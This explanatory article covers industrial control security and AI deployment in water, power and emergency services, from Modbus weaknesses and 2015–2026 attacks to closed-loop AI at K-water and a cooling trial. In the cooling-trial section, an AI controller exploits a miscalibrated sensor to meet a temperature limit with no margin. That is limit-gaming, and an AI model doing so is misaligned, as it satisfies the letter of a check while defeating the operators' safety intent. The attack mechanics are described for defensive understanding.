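# AI in the control systems of water, power and emergency services: security weaknesses and badly aimed optimisation

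## What is a SCADA system, and why was it easy to attack before AI?

Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) is the software and network that operators use to monitor and control equipment spread over a wide area, such as a water utility's wells, pumps and tanks or a power company's substations. It is part of operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or move physical equipment, as opposed to office IT, which handles email and billing. Fire and ambulance services depend on these systems indirectly, because hydrants need water pressure and dispatch centres need electricity. They also run their own computer systems to take and route calls.

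Utilities are now connecting AI to this equipment, and people tend to lump three risks together. An attacker can use AI to break into a plant, an attacker can deceive or hijack AI that the plant runs, and that AI can run the plant badly with no attacker involved. In each case the underlying control systems were weak well before anyone added AI, and the example of a single chlorine pump shows where they were weak.

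### From the chlorine probe to the operator's screen

A waterworks adds chlorine to kill germs, and a little of it, called the residual, has to stay in the water to protect it on the way to the tap. If the operators want a residual of 1.0 milligram per litre, they tell a controller to hold that value, which is called the setpoint. A setpoint can also be a pressure or a chlorine dose.

A probe downstream of the pump measures 0.8. It transmits the reading as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so on a probe with a range of 0 to 5 milligrams per litre, 0.8 comes out as 6.56 milliamps. (The scale starts at 4 so that a cut wire, which carries no current, does not look like a reading of zero.) The current arrives at a programmable logic controller (PLC), the small industrial computer that directly runs the pump. A PLC repeats one short program many times a second: read the inputs, do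 the arithmetic, set the outputs. Here the arithmetic starts from the error *e*, the setpoint minus the reading, which is 0.2. A common rule for turning the error into a pump speed *u* is

*u* = *K*₁ × *e* + *K*₂ × (the sum of *e* over time)

The first term responds to the present shortfall. The second grows for as long as a shortfall lasts, so it keeps speeding up the pump until the gap closes. An engineer picks the constants *K*₁ and *K*₂ when the plant starts up and may not change them for years. The formula doesn't encode what chlorine is or how much of it is dangerous. If somebody changes the setpoint to 10, the controller drives the chlorine level towards 10, and if a dirty probe reads low, the controller overdoses the water.

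Every few seconds a SCADA server polls the PLC over a network and collects the residual, the pump speed and any alarms. The operator sees them on a screen, the human-machine interface (HMI), and a copy goes into the historian, the store of past readings. To change a setpoint, the operator types in a new one, the server writes it into the PLC's memory, and the program uses it on its next pass. If the link drops, the PLC keeps dosing with the last setpoint it received, so a plant can lose its screens and still produce good water.

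Engineers place these components on the Purdue model, a layered map of an industrial site. One version appears in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies of six other countries. It puts the probe and the pump at level 0, the PLC at level 1, the SCADA server and the screen at level 2, the historian at level 3 and the business networks at levels 4 and 5. The model helps defenders see where to put barriers, above all between the plant and the office. An intruder who gets in by email should then have to cross several barriers to reach a pump. But if a PLC has its own cellular modem, a stranger on the internet can bypass those barriers and reach level 1 directly.

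### Why a stranger could give the pump orders

Many of the protocols that carry these commands date from a time when nobody expected outsiders to reach the network. The standard example is Modbus, which Modicon published in 1979 and plants still use widely. A Modbus command to write a value contains a device number, an operation code, a memory address and the value, but nothing to identify the sender. This did little harm on a private cable inside a fenced site, because changing how a plant dosed its chemicals meant walking into the building, as the blogger Hammer puts it in a survey of the official record. Engineers later wrapped the same messages in internet packets, which let anyone who could reach the PLC over a network write to its memory.

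Equipment of this kind stays in service for decades, because it keeps working and replacing it is expensive. Manufacturers meanwhile stop issuing security updates for it. Attackers routinely go after such end-of-life devices, according to the alert that followed the July 2026 attacks on water systems, FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). (The EPA is the US Environmental Protection Agency.)

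Even where an update exists, installing it usually means stopping the controller, and a water plant has to keep running. *Water Under Attack*, a post by Dragos, a company that sells OT security, gives the example of a flaw in Rockwell Automation controllers that lets an attacker bypass authentication. Researchers disclosed it in 2021 with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and in March 2026 CISA added it to its catalogue of actively exploited flaws. Delaying an update is not always negligent, because by Dragos' own data only 3 to 6 percent of OT vulnerabilities call for immediate action, but it is hard for a small utility to know which ones do.

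Utilities also adopted remote access, which saves driving to every tower. Hammer estimates that it lets a crew of two run a plant that once needed six. But it put controllers on the public internet, where search engines such as Shodan index them. In WaterWorld's *What recent cyberattacks reveal about securing water utility OT*, the retired automation specialist Jeremy Pollard recalls a municipality that used the password "password" on many devices, including cellular modems. Some utilities do not know which devices they have exposed. CISA (2026) warned even organisations with mature security to check for undocumented modems installed by operators, vendors or contractors. Contractors also tend to build the same network for every customer, as the FBI and the EPA noticed among the victims of 2026, so an attack that works on one town may work on the next.

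As a partial remedy, many PLCs have a key switch on the front that blocks changes to the program when set to "run". Pollard points out that it does not block changes to data, so an attacker with enough access could still rewrite a setpoint or a timer. In the chlorine example, an attacker would only need to change the setpoint.

According to Hammer's summary, the EPA reported in May 2024 that over 70 percent of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic federal requirements. The agency's examples included factory passwords that nobody had changed, one login for the whole staff, and former employees who could still get in. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. Most are small and have no IT department, and the sector has few binding cybersecurity rules.

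### Losing sight of a plant, losing control of it, and damaging it

In a loss of view, operators can no longer see what the plant is doing. For example, the screen for the chlorine pump freezes or goes blank, though the PLC may still be dosing correctly. In a loss of control, operators can no longer command the plant, because their setpoints do not arrive or because somebody else is sending different ones. Physical damage includes burst mains, burnt-out motors and flooded pumping stations. Any of these three events can lead to another, but they are distinct, and press reports of a "hacked" utility often don't make clear which happened.

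Loss of view alone can stop a plant. In February 2020 ransomware spread from a US gas operator's office network into its control network and encrypted the screens that operators watch. It never touched the controllers, and according to CISA's account, as Hammer relates it, the company never lost control. The company still shut the pipeline for about two days because it could not see what the pipeline was doing.

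False data on an operator's screen is worse than a blank screen, which at least sends someone out to look. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that attackers copied project files (a PLC's program and settings), altered them, and manipulated the data on operators' screens. Seven US agencies first issued the advisory in April 2026 and updated it on 22 July. At one victim, the attackers loaded a file that kept the normal operating logic but added instructions that overrode the ones holding the process within safe limits. Their changes also disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state with no warning to staff.

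A safety instrumented system addresses this threat. It is a separate set of sensors and logic that shuts equipment down when a reading passes a danger limit. On the chlorine line, it might be a second probe wired to its own logic unit, with its own relay that cuts power to the pump above 4 milligrams per litre. It only cuts the power and does not regulate the dose. Because it uses neither the PLC's probe nor its program, it still stops the pump if an attacker changes the setpoint to 10. Shutdown logic inside the same PLC doesn't protect against this, because anyone who can rewrite the program can also rewrite the shutdown.

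A safety system has to be truly separate from the control system it backs up. In 2017 attackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware that researchers named Triton, and the victim found out because the tampering triggered a shutdown. Full safety instrumented systems are more typical of refineries and chemical works than of a small town's waterworks, which may rely on simpler limits such as a float switch, a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount, or a chemical tank that holds only a day's supply. None of these has a network connection, so an attacker can't tamper with them remotely.

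### What attackers did, from Ukraine to Minnesota

The first confirmed blackout caused by a cyberattack happened in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. Months earlier, attackers had entered three regional power distributors through infected email attachments and collected staff passwords, which were all they needed for remote access. They then used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers at substations, while some operators watched the cursor move across their screens. They also wiped workstations and corrupted the converters that linked substations to the control rooms, which did some lasting damage and left nobody able to close the breakers remotely. About 230,000 customers lost power for up to six hours, according to the industry post-mortem that Hammer cites. Crews restored it by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

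The incident at Oldsmar, Florida, is more famous, but what happened is much less certain. In February 2021 the county sheriff announced that an intruder had used remote-desktop software at the city's water plant to raise the setpoint for sodium hydroxide, which controls acidity, from 100 parts per million to 11,100. An operator saw the change and reversed it at once, and the water stayed safe. The incident became the standard example of a hacker trying to poison a water supply. In 2023 the man who had been city manager at the time called it a non-event and said an employee had probably caused it by mistake. The FBI said it had been unable to confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. The plant's remote access was poorly secured, with one password across its computers, so Oldsmar is fair evidence of exposure, though weak evidence of an attempted poisoning.

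On a Saturday in November 2023, the screen of a controller at a booster station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, which pumps water to two townships, displayed the message "You have been hacked." The device was connected to the internet, and Hammer reports that it still had its factory password, widely reported as 1111. Operators took it offline and ran the station by hand. US agencies attribute the attack to CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The FBI counts at least 75 devices compromised in the campaign, all made by Unitronics, including at least 34 in water and wastewater systems. Besides defacing screens, the attackers replaced the valid control program on devices with their own.

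Two months later, in January 2024, a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes after attackers guessed the password to a control screen run by a vendor. The US Treasury, again as reported by Hammer, links the overflow to the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, a group that the security firm Mandiant has linked to Sandworm, a Russian military hacking unit. Muleshoe was technically more serious than Aliquippa because the intruders controlled real equipment, although the visible result was spilled water.

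The largest of these episodes began on 26 July 2026, when attackers started tampering with the controls of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The method that federal investigators describe across several states was crude. The attackers connected over the internet to two models of small Rockwell PLC, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400, and changed their network addresses and passwords. A SCADA server that polls the old address gets no reply, so the screen goes dead, and an engineer who connects directly to the device needs a password that nobody at the utility knows. The FBI and the EPA describe the attackers as "turning on and setting passwords", which suggests that some of the controllers had no password, in which case the attackers needed no flaw to get in. Dragos says they used the authentication flaw from 2021, but neither of the federal alerts of 30 July mentions a flaw.

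The effect on residents varied by town. In Braham, a city of about 1,700, the attack shut down the well and treatment plant controls and left the city with only the water in its tower. The city asked people to use as little water as possible for a few hours, according to Casey (2026), in *Amid fears of Iranian cyberattacks, Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting hackers targeted*. Staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026). The tower normally holds about two days' supply. Plymouth, with about 80,000 people, found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewage lift stations, disconnected them from the cellular network and ran the sites manually. South St. Paul and Maple Plain also kept services running, though Maple Plain declared a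 local emergency, as reported in The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026).

The figure of 30 counts water systems where investigators found malicious activity, and does not mean that every community lost service, according to a statement from Minnesota's IT agency relayed in FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*. Some effects were worse outside Minnesota. The FBI and the EPA, with reports from at least seven states, list flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. CISA mentions boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation, but later said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. It also said attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems across at least 12 states in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100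 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*, which reports both statements.

The FBI has not publicly named a culprit for the July attacks, but *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026), in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports several officials as saying that US intelligence agencies assessed Iran was likely responsible. The timing is consistent with that assessment, since the attacks came four days after the agencies had updated their warning about Iranian groups. The technique is a weaker match, because the campaign in that warning involved careful changes to control logic on other models of PLC, whereas most of the July attackers locked the owners out, though at least one organisation reported altered project files.

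### What AI had to do with it

AI probably played no part in these attacks. The Ukrainian attack predates today's language models by years. The FBI, the EPA and CISA don't mention AI in their alerts of 30 July 2026, and exploiting a factory password or an unprotected controller takes no special skill. The lack of any mention is weak evidence that the attackers didn't use AI, because investigators examine the victim's modem and PLC but rarely see the attackers' own computers, and attackers have used AI models in other intrusions. It is better evidence that the defences were too poor for attackers to need AI. The plant equipment in these accounts is also ordinary control gear that runs fixed programs rather than AI.

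Utilities are now adding several kinds of AI to this equipment. CISA's joint guidance defines "AI" broadly enough to include PLC programs and some safety instrumented systems, but concentrates on machine learning, language models and agents, whose safety and security are harder to assess. A predictive model learns from past data to estimate a number or flag a problem. It might use the historian's data to forecast tomorrow's chlorine demand or identify a pump that is starting to fail. An optimiser searches for the settings that score best on a stated objective, such as the cheapest pumping schedule that keeps every tank above its minimum, and need not involve learning. A reinforcement-learning controller learns by trial and error, usually in a simulation, to maximise a numerical reward. It could replace the two-term formula for the chlorine pump with thousands of learned numbers that no engineer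 chose. A language model takes in text and produces text. Its developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can bring different answers, whereas a PLC repeats the same calculation. An AI agent is software, here usually built on a language model, that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal. It could read an alarm, look up the pump's manual, compare the historian's records and, if it has access, write a new setpoint to the PLC.

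## Where is AI used in water, power and emergency services, and how much does it control?

The harm a wrong AI output can do depends largely on where the output goes. A model that estimates the right chlorine dose might only display its estimate on a screen, or it might change the dose with nobody watching. Deployments fall into four levels, according to how much the AI controls.

| Degree | What the AI does | On the chlorine pump | What stands between an error and the water |
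|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Flags a problem or forecasts a value | Warns that the probe may be dirty | An operator, who must work out what to do |
| Advice | Recommends a particular action | Suggests a setpoint of 1.2 | An operator, who accepts or rejects it |
| Setpoint control | Writes setpoints for ordinary controllers to hold | Changes the setpoint to 1.2 | Limits in the PLC, and any safety system |
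| Direct control | Commands the equipment | Sets the pump's speed | A safety system or a physical limit |

Engineers call an AI system "advisory" when a person decides whether to take each action it recommends. Setpoint control and direct control are both closed-loop, because no person approves each change.

CISA's joint guidance of December 2025 sorts AI uses by Purdue level. Some modern PLCs (level 1) run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state. At level 2, models search SCADA data for early signs of failing equipment. At level 3, they predict maintenance needs from historian data and recommend actions to operators. Language models and agents mostly work in the business networks, on data exported from the plant. The guidance lists both established and potential uses, so it doesn't show which ones utilities actually run. A model's level also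 doesn't reliably show how much it controls, because an optimiser on a level 3 server can write setpoints continuously while a model inside a PLC may only raise an alarm.

At the levels above the PLCs, almost every use of AI in the table is for monitoring or advice. Under the guidance, owners should limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. K-water, South Korea's state water corporation, gives AI much more control.

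### Water: chemicals, pumps and aeration

K-water piloted AI in 2020 at its Hwaseong plant, which can treat 260,000 cubic metres of water a day. By the end of 2025 it had converted 43 large treatment plants to AI, according to a May 2026 report in the Korean newspaper Asia Today, *사람 경험 대신 축적 데이터…‘AI 정수장’ 물관리 판 바꾼다*.

Chemical dosing is the clearest example of what the AI controls there. River water carries fine particles that don't settle by themselves, so a plant adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes them clump. Operators used to test a sample in the lab, compare it with past records and set the dose by hand, which took more than 30 minutes when the river changed suddenly. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a presentation by the corporation, describes the software that replaced this process. The software uses the water's temperature, acidity, cloudiness and electrical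 conductivity to classify it as one of ten types, such as heavy rainfall or excessive algae. A regression model then predicts the dose, and the plant applies it automatically. The models use standard methods, such as random forests, and are trained on one to three years of plant data.

The same cycle of measurement, prediction and action runs every one to five minutes across eight processes. It sets valve openings, chlorine doses, mixer speeds and filter schedules, so by K-water's account this is closed-loop AI. Two groups of visitors gave similar descriptions, though they took guided tours and did not audit the plant. Tokyo's waterworks staff toured Hwaseong in October 2024, and Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *A1-HRD 17th Meeting* (2025) records that human involvement in the dosing rates was "minimal". Leaders of the American Water Works Association also visited, and the association describes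 AI controlling the inlet valves, dosing, filtration and energy use.

The Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology demonstrated a more cautious design in December 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* reports that seven models predict coagulant doses at one-hour intervals, and software tests each predicted dose in a simulated plant before applying it to the real one.

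Pump scheduling is a job for an optimiser. If electricity costs *p*ₜ in hour *t* and the pumps use an amount *E*ₜ, the optimiser looks for the schedule that

minimises the sum of *p*ₜ × *E*ₜ over the day, while every tank stays between its lowest and highest permitted level.

K-water's energy system forecasts demand, calculates the lowest pressure that its reservoirs need, and chooses which pumps to run to deliver it. It is unclear whether a person approves the schedule. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* says the system "suggests optimal operation plans", which sounds like advice, but also describes AI turning pumps on and off. The system also raises an alarm when it expects power use to exceed a target, which is only monitoring. AI can therefore have more control over some tasks than others within the same "AI-run" plant. K-water rates its plants at Level 1 ("initial autonomous operation"),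 where Level 3 is full autonomy, but Asia Today doesn't explain what software at Level 1 may do without approval.

Published figures for the savings differ. K-water claims on its own page that chemical costs fell by more than 4 percent and electricity costs by more than 5 percent. *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, published by the infrastructure certification scheme Blue Dot Network, reports 14 percent less chemical use and 10 percent less power use. A World Economic Forum award citation, quoted in Aquatech's *K-Water teams up with OpenAI for water management*, gives savings of 19 percent for chemicals and 10 percent for power. Some of the difference may be because the figures cover different years, or because some measure costs and others measure quantities. All the figures probably come from K-water, and none comes with a comparison to similar plants without the AI.

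Asia Today reports savings of 9.4 billion won in 2024 and 11 billion won in 2025 from systems that cost 48.1 billion won to build. In Shin's breakdown of a similar annual total, $6.79 million, half the savings come from chemicals and electricity. Nearly all the rest come from cheaper inspections, because software now monitors equipment for faults such as worn bearings. A utility could get the inspection savings without letting AI control anything.

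At sewage works, AI is used mainly to control aeration. Bacteria that break down sewage need oxygen, and the blowers that supply it use 30 to 40 percent of a works' electricity. The Korean company SK ecoplant tested its AI in 2024 at a works that can treat 70,000 cubic metres a day, and says it cut blower energy by about 37.2 percent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*. That would be 11 to 15 percent of the site's total electricity. But the same article says works mostly leave their blowers on high because adjusting them around the clock is difficult. An ordinary feedback controller with an oxygen probe would also use less energy than blowers left on high, so it is unclear how much of the saving needed AI.

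### A closed-loop trial in detail: cooling two commercial sites

There are better measurements of AI in the cooling of large buildings, where mistakes matter less than in drinking water. Chillers remove heat from the water that circulates to cool a building's air, and cooling towers release that heat outside. A rule-based controller normally decides which machines run and what temperatures they hold. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a learned controller against such rules at a university campus and at a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. The researchers worked for DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems, so they were reporting on their own product.

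Every five minutes the controller took in 50 measurements and chose 12 values, including water temperatures, pump flows and the number of cooling towers in use. Its reward was the plant's energy consumption with a minus sign, so the highest reward meant the lowest consumption. On its own that would be a terrible objective, since a plant uses least energy when it is off. The researchers therefore posed a constrained problem:

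maximise the expected sum of γᵗ × *r*ₜ, subject to *x* ≤ *a*ₜ ≤ *y* and *c*(future readings) ≤ *L*

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ is a factor that can give later rewards less weight. The action *a*ₜ has to stay between the bounds *x* and *y*. The function *c* gives a value that has to stay below the limit *L*, such as the highest water temperature over the coming minutes. Engineers and building managers settled on 59 constraints on actions and 24 on readings. Software can enforce the constraints on actions by never issuing a forbidden command, but it can't guarantee that readings stay within their limits, because readings also depend on the weather and the building.

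At each step the program generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. Ten neural networks, trained from different random starting points, predicted each combination's energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with the readings that had to stay within limits. The program averaged the ten predictions and added one standard deviation as a safety margin, so the margin grew when the networks disagreed. It discarded any combination that would cross a limit, then normally chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar penalty for disagreement. In 5 percent of steps it instead tried a promising combination on which the networks disagreed, to gather data. The networks were retrained daily. The researchers used hand-written rules to set the number of running chillers, because a chiller must not switch on and off more than once in two hours and the networks predicted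 only 15 minutes ahead.

Early versions had a fault that ordinary accuracy scores missed. The old controller had kept many settings constant, so the networks learned to ignore the settings and predict energy use from the other measurements. Their predictions were accurate but useless for choosing which settings to change. The researchers wrote tests that changed one setting at a time and checked whether the prediction moved as an expert would expect. They also trained the networks on data from days when the AI was in control, though they had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

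Each trial lasted three months, and the AI and the old rules controlled the cooling on alternate days. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. AI control used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other, and readings went outside their limits about as often as under the old rules. Engineers had tuned those rules beforehand, so savings could be larger at an average plant. But both trials ran in the milder part of the year, and the AI saved most in cool weather at low load, so the results may overstate the savings over a full year in a hot climate.

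The old control rules stayed in place throughout. An operator had to flip a switch before the AI could control anything, and the building's management system could still alter an unsafe command. The system went back to those rules if the AI broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. Either side could also switch the AI off by hand.

One of the AI's methods for saving energy relied on a badly calibrated sensor. A chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the main pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The AI set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main pipe to exactly 45°F. This met the limit but left no margin, so if the main thermometer had been the one reading low, the water would have been too warm. That would make an office uncomfortable, but a comparable error in a chlorine dose could make people ill.

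The trials built on earlier work at Google's data centres, which Luo and colleagues say used a similar algorithm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the trials at the two sites as field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout, and does not count the data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. Commercial products have followed. Trane bought BrainBox AI, which sells autonomous control of heating and cooling. Jim Gao, who worked on the data-centre project, co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control for data centres. Sales of these products are not evidence that waterworks or power companies have adopted the method.

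### Power: forecasts, fault screening and control rooms

Power grids were heavily automated long before machine learning. Protective relays open breakers within a fraction of a second of a short circuit, and central software adjusts generators every few seconds to keep the grid's frequency steady. Most of this automation follows fixed rules. Machine learning is used mainly to forecast demand, wind and sunshine.

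ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the grid operator for most of Texas, describes decision support that gives operators real-time insights and recommendations. These recommendations are advisory, but a forecast can affect the grid more directly. Every five minutes ERCOT runs an optimiser, which works out the cheapest mix of generation that the power lines can carry and sends each generator its target output. An error in the demand forecast it uses can reach the power stations without anyone having approved that number. At a demand of 60,000 megawatts, a 2 percent error is 1,200 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Grid operators keep reserves for such errors, as they did when forecasts came from older statistical methods.

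When a power line falls on dry ground or asphalt, the current may be too small to trip an ordinary relay, even though the line is still live and can start a fire. A neural network could help detect such a fault by looking for the irregular pattern it leaves in the current. IEEE PES PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, from a committee of power engineers, lists this as an emerging application, along with early detection of voltage instability. The network is used for monitoring if it only alerts the control room, but it has direct control if it opens the breaker itself, in which case a false alarm cuts off customers.

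Control rooms have been slow to adopt AI. PJM (2024), which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, wrote that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight" and named five needs that operators must meet before they can deploy and sustain it. Utilities are more interested in AI than they were. In Utility Dive, Jeremy Renshaw of the Electric Power Research Institute says that executives who were sceptical five years ago now use AI, drones and cloud computing in innovative projects. But using drones to inspect equipment is different from operating the grid, and general statements like Renshaw's are not evidence of closed-loop control.

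### Emergency services: mostly dispatch software

Emergency call centres use computer-aided dispatch software, which records the caller's location, assigns the emergency a code and lists the nearest available crews. Call-handling AI connects to this software and to the phone system. It can transcribe or translate a call, suggest how urgent it is or recommend which ambulance to send. Some centres also use voice agents on their non-emergency lines. An error in these systems can delay help and lead to a death, but they are not SCADA systems and don't open valves or breakers.

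The best test of call triage was a randomised trial in Copenhagen that Blomberg and colleagues published in 2021. Software analysed 169,049 emergency calls and flagged 5,242 as possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw the alert for about half of the flagged calls, chosen at random. They recognised 93.1 percent of the confirmed arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5 percent when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. About seven in eight flagged calls were not confirmed arrests. The trial suggests that advice can add little when the people receiving it are already good at the task.

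The classic failure in automated dispatch happened in London in 1992 and did not involve machine learning. On 26 October the London Ambulance Service switched to software that chose ambulances automatically. The software lost track of where vehicles were, so it sent two ambulances to some calls and left others waiting. Staff went back to a partly manual system the next day. A machine-learning model that recommends ambulances would need the same location data and would make the same kinds of mistakes if the data were out of date.

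Outdoor warning sirens and traffic-signal priority are closer to SCADA, because a remote command operates physical equipment. In April 2017 somebody set off all 156 of Dallas's sirens with a radio signal. Signal priority gives an approaching fire engine a green light, and AI could predict when the engine will reach each junction. If conflicting directions both turn green, a separate device in the signal cabinet normally switches the lights to flashing, so a bad prediction should cause a delay rather than a collision.

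### How common is closed-loop AI in 2026?

There appears to be no public count of closed-loop AI in any of these sectors, and one would be hard to make because the total depends on what counts as AI. Under CISA's broad definition, which includes PLC programs, closed-loop AI is already everywhere, and the five-minute optimisers that direct power stations would count too. Some owners may also have acquired learned models unintentionally, because suppliers now build AI into control devices. Under the joint guidance, buyers should demand details of such features and control over switching them off.

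If only learned models count, K-water's 43 plants are the clearest case of closed-loop AI in routine service, and the system is just beginning to spread beyond them. Its first commercial use abroad is a contract worth about 1.1 billion won for a plant in Ho Chi Minh City, according to The Korea Herald's *K-water brings AI water management tech to Vietnam*. Busan Metropolitan City plans to finish its own AI plant in 2029, and the Korean government is considering the technology for more than 400 local plants. The Korea Times' *K-water signs MOU with Austin to share AI water management technology* (2026) reports that Austin, Texas, and K-water signed a memorandum in October 2026 for joint proof-of-concept projects.

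In power and emergency services, the documented uses of learned models are mostly monitoring and advice. Closed-loop control by learned models is therefore probably still uncommon in all three sectors outside Korea's waterworks. But companies have little reason to publish how they control their plants, so it could be more common than published accounts show.

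## What new routes into a control system does AI open, and how can they be closed?

An AI model needs measurements from the plant, and its output has to reach an operator or a controller. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the data and the output both cross the plant's boundary, and the vendor usually needs some way in to maintain the model. Attackers could use any of these connections. They could also tamper with the training data or the model file before the model reaches the plant.

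Vendors connect AI to the aeration controls at sewage works, for example, in very different ways. An ordinary controller might run the blowers to hold dissolved oxygen at a setpoint of 2 milligrams per litre, while an AI optimiser lowers the setpoint when the sewage is weak, to save electricity. If an attacker pushed the setpoint close to zero, the bacteria that remove ammonia would stop working and ammonia could reach the river.

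### Plant data going out

A vendor can pull data from the plant, or the plant can push data to the vendor. In a pull design, the vendor's software logs in to a server at the plant and reads what it needs. The plant then has to accept connections from outside, and anyone who steals the login gets the same access, which might include sending commands if the server can send them. In a push design, a machine at the plant sends out copies of the readings and accepts no incoming connections. In their joint guidance of December 2025, CISA and its partners prefer push designs or brokered ones, where an intermediate machine passes the data along so that the two sides never connect directly.

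Vendors often describe their connections as "one-way", but this may mean only that the plant starts every connection. The cloud can still reply, as a website does when a browser requests a page, so a compromised cloud service could send something harmful back. A plant is better protected if it uses a protocol that needs no reply and a firewall that blocks return traffic, but somebody could later misconfigure the firewall. No change of settings can reverse a data diode, because its hardware can carry data in only one direction, for example over an optical link with a transmitter at the plant end and only a receiver at the other.

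*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote with agencies from several other countries, recommends outbound-only traffic where possible and suggests considering hardware controls at high-risk sites. It also points out that a diode guarantees only the direction of traffic. A diode does not check the data or protect it after it leaves. The NCSC advises against fitting one diode in each direction and letting software manage the two flows, because the software inside the plant then has to process untrusted content again.

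The NCSC's pattern for sharing the historian would be enough for most AI that only reads data. The plant copies the historian's records one way into a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a separate network segment between the plant and the office, and outside systems query the copy. An attacker who took over the copy could steal readings or feed the model false ones, but would have no connection from there to a PLC.

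A vendor's cloud may hold years of flows, pressures and doses from many utilities. An attacker who could only read this data could still learn how each plant normally behaves and when it has the least spare capacity. CISA warns that centralised data of this kind can help attackers target their attacks more precisely. The agencies are most concerned about network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety documents, which stay accurate for years. A pressure reading goes out of date faster, but if a vendor trains a model on it, traces of the reading can remain in the model after the original is gone.

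The best defence is to send the vendor less data. An aeration model needs oxygen, ammonia and flow readings, but not a network diagram or the alarm limits on the chlorine line. A contract can specify where the vendor stores the data, who can read it and whether the vendor may train other models on it. But a contract can't fully protect the data from a foreign government that has legal power over the vendor, which is another reason to keep engineering documents out of the cloud.

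### Commands coming back

If a cloud service can write setpoints, an attacker could change them by taking over the service, or an account that can change its output, without breaking into the plant. The attacker could then do whatever the PLC allows that service to do, so the defence depends on how narrow those permissions are.

The aeration optimiser needs to write only one value, the oxygen setpoint. A gateway in front of the PLC can pass that value and reject every other write command. The plant can also program the PLC to refuse any setpoint outside, say, 1 to 3 milligrams per litre. An attacker who took over the cloud could still treat the sewage badly or waste electricity, but couldn't switch off the blowers or change the PLC's program. With a protocol like Modbus, the gateway also has to check who sent the command.

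NCSC goes further and says monitoring, analytics and business systems should have no direct control over plant equipment. But vendors already sell cloud optimisation software that sends setpoints to PLCs. Veolia's *Hubgrade Digital Solutions* describes software that does this continuously, and says it is installed at over 100 wastewater plants and installations.

*Hubgrade Connectivity*, a connection guide from Veolia's Danish subsidiary Krüger, describes one protection. The cloud service regularly updates a "keep-alive" signal. If the PLC receives no update within a set time, it treats the connection as lost, ignores the cloud's setpoints and returns to its own control. This protects the plant from a broken link or a cloud outage. It does little against an attacker who controls a service that is still running, because the signal keeps updating. In that case, the limits in the PLC protect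 the plant.

### Two designs for the same aeration optimiser

The same model can run in an advisory or a write-access design. In the advisory design, the plant sends readings out over a one-way link, the model's recommendation appears on a screen, and an operator types the setpoint into SCADA. In the write-access design, the cloud service sends the setpoint directly to the PLC.

| What the utility has to trust | Advisory design | Write-access design |
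|---|---|---|
| The sensors | Bad readings lead to bad advice | Bad readings lead to bad setpoints |
| The vendor's staff, accounts and cloud | Not to mislead the operator | Not to send harmful setpoints |
| The model and its updates | An operator can reject a bad result | A bad result takes effect unless the PLC rejects it |
| The network boundary | To let data out and nothing in | To let one kind of command in and nothing else |
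| The operator | To spot bad advice before acting on it | To notice a problem after the setpoint has changed |
| The PLC's limits | To catch an operator's mistake | To catch anything the cloud gets wrong |
| The fallback | The PLC holds the operator's last setpoint | The PLC must detect the loss and switch control |

The engineering company Jacobs used something close to the advisory design in Tucson, Arizona, from April 2022 to July 2024. Three of its staff, Martinez, Registe and Rickermann (2025), describe it in *Development and Deployment of Data-driven Optimization Models in Full Scale Wastewater Treatment*. A connector "configured with one-way communication" sent plant data to a cloud platform, where a model recommended how to reduce aeration power while removing enough nitrogen. Operators used its recommendations 65 percent of the time, and the company estimates power use fell by 15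 to 20 percent. Across the eight water and wastewater plants where Jacobs has deployed such models, operators accepted 54 percent of the recommendations.

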